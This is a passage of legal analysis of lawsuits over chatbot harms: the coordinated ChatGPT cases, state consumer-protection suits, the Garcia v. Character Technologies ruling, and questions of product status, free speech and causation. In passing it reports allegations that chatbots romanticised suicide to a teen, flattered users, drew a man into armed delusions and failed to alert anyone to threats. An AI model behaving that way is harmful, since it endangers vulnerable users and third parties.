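Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request on 3 February 2026. His order covered twelve cases under the title *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, JCCP 5431: the original eight, First County Bank's and three newer ones. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted thirteen after the hearing. The thirteenth was probably a suit by Taylor Rose Knowlton, which Murphy left out because he had no proof of proper notice. He paused all the cases and barred new challenges to the complaints until a coordination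 judge took over.

The state's Judicial Council, which has the final say on coordination, approved a first batch of ten cases in March, according to *California Court Coordinates 10 Product Liability Actions Involving ChatGPT* (Mealey's, 2026). The proceeding then went to Judge Ethan Schulman, who in August approved a plaintiffs' leadership team of four co-lead counsel, one liaison and a six-member steering committee. *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (MLex, 2026) reports that he told the lawyers to work together "without undue disagreement or delay" and said he would change the team if they did not. By then, Microsoft, OpenAI's investor and partner, was also a defendant.

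The proceeding had grown to 33 suits by 1 December 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The court appears not to have ruled on a demurrer or set a trial date. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product, an issue the Focal still described as central to the cases. More than fifteen months after the Raines sued, apparently no court had ruled that their theory could proceed, whereas most of Garcia's claims were allowed to proceed within seven months.

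### The wider wave

Tech Justice Law announced three more San Francisco suits on 16 October 2026. *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (Gibson, 2026) lists claims including product liability, invasion of privacy, manslaughter and deliberate encouragement of suicide. One suit concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. His family alleges that he first used ChatGPT for schoolwork and photo captions. After he mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius, it allegedly acted as a philosophy mentor and romanticised the deaths of ancient Stoics.

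The pattern resembles Adam's, but Mathias died a year after Adam. By then OpenAI had answered the Raines' suit and announced parental controls, so the company would struggle to claim it could not have foreseen such a case. His father told the Focal that the family had not worried about ChatGPT at all, which supports a claim that OpenAI should have warned them.

Other private suits have less in common with Garcia's. A Florida pastor blames ChatGPT's medical advice for a delay in treatment that ended in a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. His case resembles a claim about bad professional advice more than one about emotional dependence.

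Several plaintiffs never used the chatbot themselves. Edelson represents families of the victims of a February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The families allege that OpenAI staff had identified the shooter's account as a serious risk and that the company did not tell the police. The firm is also suing Google over its Gemini chatbot, which allegedly drew a man into delusions and sent him, armed, to an area near Miami's airport.

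These cases raise the question of what a company owes to people harmed by its users. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Garcia did not face that question because the person harmed in her case was the company's own user.

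One of Edelson's clients won a court order with a narrower request. She sued OpenAI in April 2026, alleging that her ex-boyfriend had used ChatGPT to stalk her. Within days, a San Francisco judge ordered the company to keep his account locked until a further hearing and to hand over his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. The order did not decide whether OpenAI was liable.

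State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida filed its case in June 2026. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October with separate complaints that share lawyers and long identical passages. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, trace many of the claims to the states' earlier cases against Meta, which had settled in August.

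The states rely mainly on consumer-protection law. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. Garcia made a similar claim, but it was one of her eleven claims and concerned characters that pretended to be human. The states already had a model in the Meta litigation and could have brought these suits without Garcia's. Her case may have made chatbots a more urgent target, but the states' complaints draw more on the social media cases.

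## The May 2025 ruling and what later courts and defendants have made of it

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on the motions to dismiss Garcia's case and let every claim but one go forward (*Garcia v. Character Technologies*, 785 F. Supp. 3d 1157). Conway took Garcia's allegations as true, as judges do at this stage, so she did not find that the app was defective, that Google knew of a danger, or that anyone caused Sewell's death.

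Even careful summaries can make the order sound stronger than it was. Rinkerman (2026), in *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*, explains the point about pleading in a footnote, but his list of the rulings includes unqualified statements that Google aided and abetted the startup and that the defendants failed to give a proper warning.

### Whether the app is a product

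Courts that refuse to treat ideas or words as products can still treat the medium that carries them as a product, and Conway used that distinction. The main Florida case she relied on was *Brookes v. Lyft*, in which a man hit by a Lyft driver claimed that the company's app had distracted the driver. A state trial court held that the app was a product because the claim arose from a defect in the app, not from any idea it expressed.

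Conway applied the same test. She held that Character.AI is a product "so far as Plaintiff's claims arise from defects in the Character ...", but not where they arise from ideas or expressions in the app.

Little authority supports this. *Brookes* is itself a trial court ruling, and her other close example, a case against the dating app Grindr, was a recommendation that no judge had adopted before the parties ended the suit. *Brookes* is also an easier case because a distracting app is dangerous whatever is on the screen, whereas the chatbot allegedly harmed Sewell through what its messages meant to him.

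Conway gave examples of content and of design choices but did not classify all of Garcia's allegations. She described the sexual conversations and the remarks about suicide as content. She listed the failure to confirm users' ages, the lack of a reporting mechanism, the human mannerisms and the lack of any way to exclude indecent material as design choices. She reasoned that the harmful conversations were "only possible because of the alleged design defects". Taken alone, that reasoning would turn almost any complaint about an app's words into a complaint about its design, so the limit set by the words "so far as" in her holding is important.

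### Sorting the alleged defects

The table applies Conway's line to five defects that plaintiffs have alleged, some of them in the later OpenAI cases.

| Alleged defect | Side of the line | What complicates it |
|---|---|---|
| No age check | App; on Conway's list | Little, since the check comes before any conversation |
| No reporting tool | App; on Conway's list | Little, since a button works the same way whatever the chatbot writes |
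| Human-like manner | App; on Conway's list | Typing dots are part of the interface, but "Uhm" and claims to be human are words |
| Flattering replies | Unclear; Conway did not consider it | Training may produce the flattery, but users meet it only in what the replies express |
| Not ending a conversation about self-harm | Probably app | The cut-off is a function, but the subject of the conversation triggers it |

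The last item probably belongs on the app side because Conway treated the lack of a filter for indecent content as a design choice. A filter also has to respond to what a conversation is about.

Flattery is harder to classify as either a design defect or content. The plaintiffs suing OpenAI can argue that agreement is a general property of the product because the company trained its model to agree with people on any subject. OpenAI can answer that the only remedy is to make the chatbot express different opinions. Much may depend on whether the plaintiffs have tests showing the same tendency across hundreds of topics, which would look like proof of a defect, or just a few quoted replies from one conversation, which would look like a complaint about content.

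Goldman, a law professor who writes about internet law, calls the line "illusory" because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. He also argues that design is part of a developer's expression, and that a missing age check cannot be a defect because the First Amendment forbids the government from requiring one. That last point weakened in June 2025, when the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to check ages, though the decision did not concern chatbots.

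His first objection is right about flattery and partly right about human mannerisms, but it is wrong about the missing reporting button, because a jury could decide whether the app should have had one without reading any messages. Conway's distinction seems usable for some defects and nearly useless for others, and the second kind is central to the ChatGPT cases.

### Speech and Section 230

The defendants' broadest argument was that the First Amendment barred every claim because users have a right to receive the chatbot's output. The Free Speech Center at MTSU reported that their lawyers also warned that a contrary ruling could have a "chilling effect" on the AI industry.

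Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights. She compared the company to a beer seller whom the Supreme Court had allowed to challenge a law restricting sales to young men. But the defendants still had to show that the output was speech, and she was "not prepared" to hold that it was "at this stage".

Conway reasoned that the defendants had relied on analogies to video games and social media without explaining how a chatbot resembled them. The Supreme Court protected video games because they communicate ideas through devices such as characters, dialogue and plot. Conway also drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case about social media. Barrett asked whether a human makes an expressive choice when a platform lets a language model decide which posts are hateful. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like that model's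 decisions than like a rule written by a person.

Critics objected most to this part of the order. Goldman wrote that stringing words together is the definition of speech, and that the real uncertainty is over who the speaker is. FIRE similarly argued in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that protection "does not waver simply because speakers use new or different technology".

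*Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, objects in more detail. It argues that Barrett was discussing software that removes other people's posts, whereas Character.AI writes new text. It also argues that if the rights at stake belong to the users who read that text, it should not matter whether anyone at the company made an editorial choice. This second argument is the strongest of the criticisms, because Conway had just accepted that the case was about users' rights. Her doubts make more sense if protection requires a person who means something by the words, but she didn't explain why a reader's right would depend on that.

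Garcia's lawyers had argued for roughly that requirement. Conway agreed with the defendants that the test of expressive intent comes from cases about conduct, such as flag burning, but concluded that ordinary speech must be expressive too. After the ruling, Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025) praised her for reaching what it called the core issue, whether the language model is a defective product. Meetali Jain, one of Garcia's lawyers, said in a statement published by the Center for Humane Technology that the judge had recognised a grieving mother's right of access to the courts. Neither statement addresses the critics' arguments about speech. The better defence of the order is that Conway left the speech question open and invited fuller argument later.

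AEI expects a ruling that chatbot output is speech to defeat most negligence claims unless the plaintiff can meet the Supreme Court's demanding test for incitement to violence. Such a ruling would not give chatbot makers complete immunity, since people can already sue over some kinds of speech. In July 2026 a Delaware judge let the conservative activist Robby Starbuck pursue a defamation claim over false statements by Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, including accusations of sexual assault, according to Claims Journal (2026). Starbuck's claim is about the words themselves, so it does not depend on Conway's distinction.

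Conway's order does not mention Section 230, even in its account of the defendants' arguments. The defence would have been awkward for them, since Character Technologies' own model generated the replies. Goldman suspects that the defendants relied on users' rights partly to avoid taking a position on who publishes the chatbot's output. OpenAI has since raised Section 230 against the Raines, but neither side can cite Conway's order on the issue.

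### Google, the founders and the claim that failed

Conway let both theories against Google proceed. The first was that Google made a component of the app. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, and that the app could not have existed without Google's computing power. Garcia identified the defect as the human-like character of the model built into the app. Conway held that the startup's use of technology similar to what Google had already made public was not enough on its own to support this theory.

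The second theory, aiding and abetting, required actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it. Conway inferred knowledge from allegations that Google's own researchers had warned about LaMDA, the chatbot Character.AI's founders built at Google. For substantial help, she relied on cloud services that Google had allegedly tailored to the startup. She distinguished this from a Supreme Court case in which Twitter had given terrorists only the service it gave everyone.

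Both inferences would have been harder to support with evidence. The warnings concerned an earlier model at a different company, and the cloud partnership dates from May 2023, after Sewell had started using the app. Goldman points out that Google might have shown that it or the startup had since fixed the problem. He also worries that the component theory could make any company that licenses a language model strictly liable for what others build with it. The order does not go that far, because it relied on Google's alleged involvement in this particular app, but Conway did not say how much involvement is enough.

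Garcia conceded that the ordinary rules gave a Florida court no power over the founders. She argued that they had controlled the company so completely, and for an improper purpose, that its ties to Florida counted as theirs. Conway found allegations that "conceivably could support" this argument, although the complaint never used the legal term for it. She let Garcia gather evidence on the point and allowed the founders to renew their objection after 90 days. The claims against Alphabet were dismissed without prejudice at Garcia's request.

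The claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress failed on two grounds. Florida courts typically require offensive physical contact to find conduct outrageous enough, and the conduct here took place entirely online. It was also directed at Sewell, and his mother was not present. A surviving child who sued in Florida would still face the problem of no physical contact.

Some of the remaining claims survived with little support. Conway kept the negligence per se claim because neither side had properly argued whether a text conversation can simulate sexual activity. Garcia's single sentence about keeping Sewell off the app was enough to sustain the failure-to-warn claim. Goldman asks whether a mother who didn't use the app would have seen a warning inside it.

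On negligence, Conway rejected the argument that controlling the app amounted to having custody of Sewell. She still found that the defendants owed a duty of care, because they had allegedly released something they knew was risky and could control the risk.

### Why the order persuades but does not bind

American judges must follow the courts above them, but not other trial judges, even in the same district. Judges in other chatbot cases can therefore ignore Conway's ruling if its reasoning does not convince them. Conway was likewise free to ignore *Angelilli v. Activision*, an Illinois ruling that rejected addiction claims over the game Roblox on First Amendment grounds, though Goldman complains that she did not discuss it.

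The order's influence also varies by issue. State law determines whether an app is a product, so Conway applied Florida's rules, and a California judge has to apply California's. Her reasoning on speech is relevant in any state because the First Amendment is the same everywhere, but it is the least settled part of the order.

The defendants sought a binding answer by asking Conway to certify an immediate appeal on the speech and aiding-and-abetting questions. FIRE supported them, calling her First Amendment analysis "cursory" on its case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. Garcia's side replied that the speech questions might be "controversial, important, or potentially influential" but would do little to move the case along, according to Mealey's *Family* (2025). Conway refused to accept four outside briefs, which she considered unhelpful in deciding whether to certify the appeal,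 according to Mealey's *Judge Won't Consider Amicus Briefs In Deciding AI Speech Appeal Certification* (2025).

The judge denied an immediate appeal on 15 July 2025. According to MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025), she reasoned that the case would go forward even if the appeals court reversed her. The settlement then removed the chance of a later appeal.

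### Tests in other courts

McWaters and Stubblefield (2026), lawyers who defend companies, wrote in *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law* that the order had moved AI platforms from the law of services into product liability. They also cited the title of the San Francisco proceeding, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, as a sign that courts were willing to embrace the theory. The title is weak evidence, since the judge who coordinated those cases did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product.

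In *Lyons v. OpenAI*, the court refused on 13 April 2026 to put the case on hold. The decision let the litigation continue, but the court did not rule on the merits of the claims or on Conway's reasoning.

The suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University test the order more directly. Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba died in the attack, sued OpenAI in a different Florida federal district in May 2026. She pleads strict liability for defective design and failure to warn, and several forms of negligence. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that in October OpenAI asked the court to dismiss three suits over the shooting, arguing that ChatGPT is not a product and that a chatbot is not liable for the criminal use of factual information. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a widow had told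 the court that month that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct.

Conway's distinction would divide Joshi's case. Joshi's claim that ChatGPT should have alerted a human to an imminent threat concerns a missing function, while her claim that it gave the gunman useful answers concerns information, which is the part OpenAI's argument applies to. Conway's reasoning on duty may help the victims' families more than her ruling on products does, because the Florida rule she applied covers anyone who creates a foreseeable risk of harming others. OpenAI replies that it could not have foreseen this attack. Florida's attorney general also sued OpenAI in 2026, and that suit too includes strict liability claims, so another judge may have to decide whether ChatGPT is a product.

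Google faces the same theory over Gemini, but as the chatbot's maker, so the plaintiffs don't need the component argument. O'Brien (2026) reported in March that the father of Jonathan Gavalas, the man Gemini allegedly sent to an area near Miami's airport, had sued Google for wrongful death and product liability. According to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026), Google argued in May, evidently in that case, that a chatbot's "dynamic outputs" are not suitable targets for product liability.

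Google has a point, because a design defect is normally the same in every copy of a product, and a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. But all users get their replies from the same trained model. A plaintiff who shows that the model tends to give bad answers therefore has a claim closer to an ordinary design defect claim than one who relies on a single bad answer.

A second Gemini suit includes a claim that does not depend on whether the chatbot is a product. The suit concerns a 13-year-old who allegedly began using the chatbot on a school laptop. Besides design defect and failure to warn, her lawyers rely on California's companion chatbot law, which took effect in 2026, according to EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026). That law was written for chatbots, although Google could still dispute whether Gemini is the kind it covers.

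The nearest thing to a jury test came in a social media case. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design and operation of their platforms in a suit brought by a young woman known as K.G.M. Hers was one of a group of California suits in which the judge had ruled in 2023 that social media platforms are not products, but had let the negligence claims continue. She therefore won on a design theory without the product classification that Garcia's lawyers had worked hard to secure. Chatbot plaintiffs usually plead negligence too, so losing on the product question would not necessarily end their cases, though they would have to prove that the company was careless.

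The comparison has limits because endless scrolling works the same way whatever the posts contain, so it is easier to separate from content than a chatbot's manner of speaking.

### Causation

The K.G.M. jury also found that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in causing the plaintiff's harm. No judge or jury appears to have weighed evidence on causation in a chatbot case.

Other possible causes, such as Sewell's mood disorder or the earlier risk factors OpenAI cites in Adam Raine's case, would not automatically defeat a claim at trial, but they would help the defence considerably. A suicide also raises the question of whether the person's own act relieves the company of responsibility. K.G.M. was alive to describe what the platforms had done to her, while families in the death cases must rely largely on chat logs and on people who often knew nothing about the conversations.

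The plaintiff must also connect the harm to the particular defect, and Conway's distinction between the app's features and its content makes this difficult. The missing reporting tool clearly concerns the app's features, but it is hard to show that Sewell would have used one or that a report would have saved him. The final messages are much closer to his death, but they are the clearest example of content. An age check may be the plaintiffs' best answer to both problems, because it is plainly a feature of the app and a working one would have kept a 14-year-old out of an adults-only service. The adults suing OpenAI cannot make that argument and will probably have to prove that disputed features, such as flattery and the failure to end a conversation, caused the harm.
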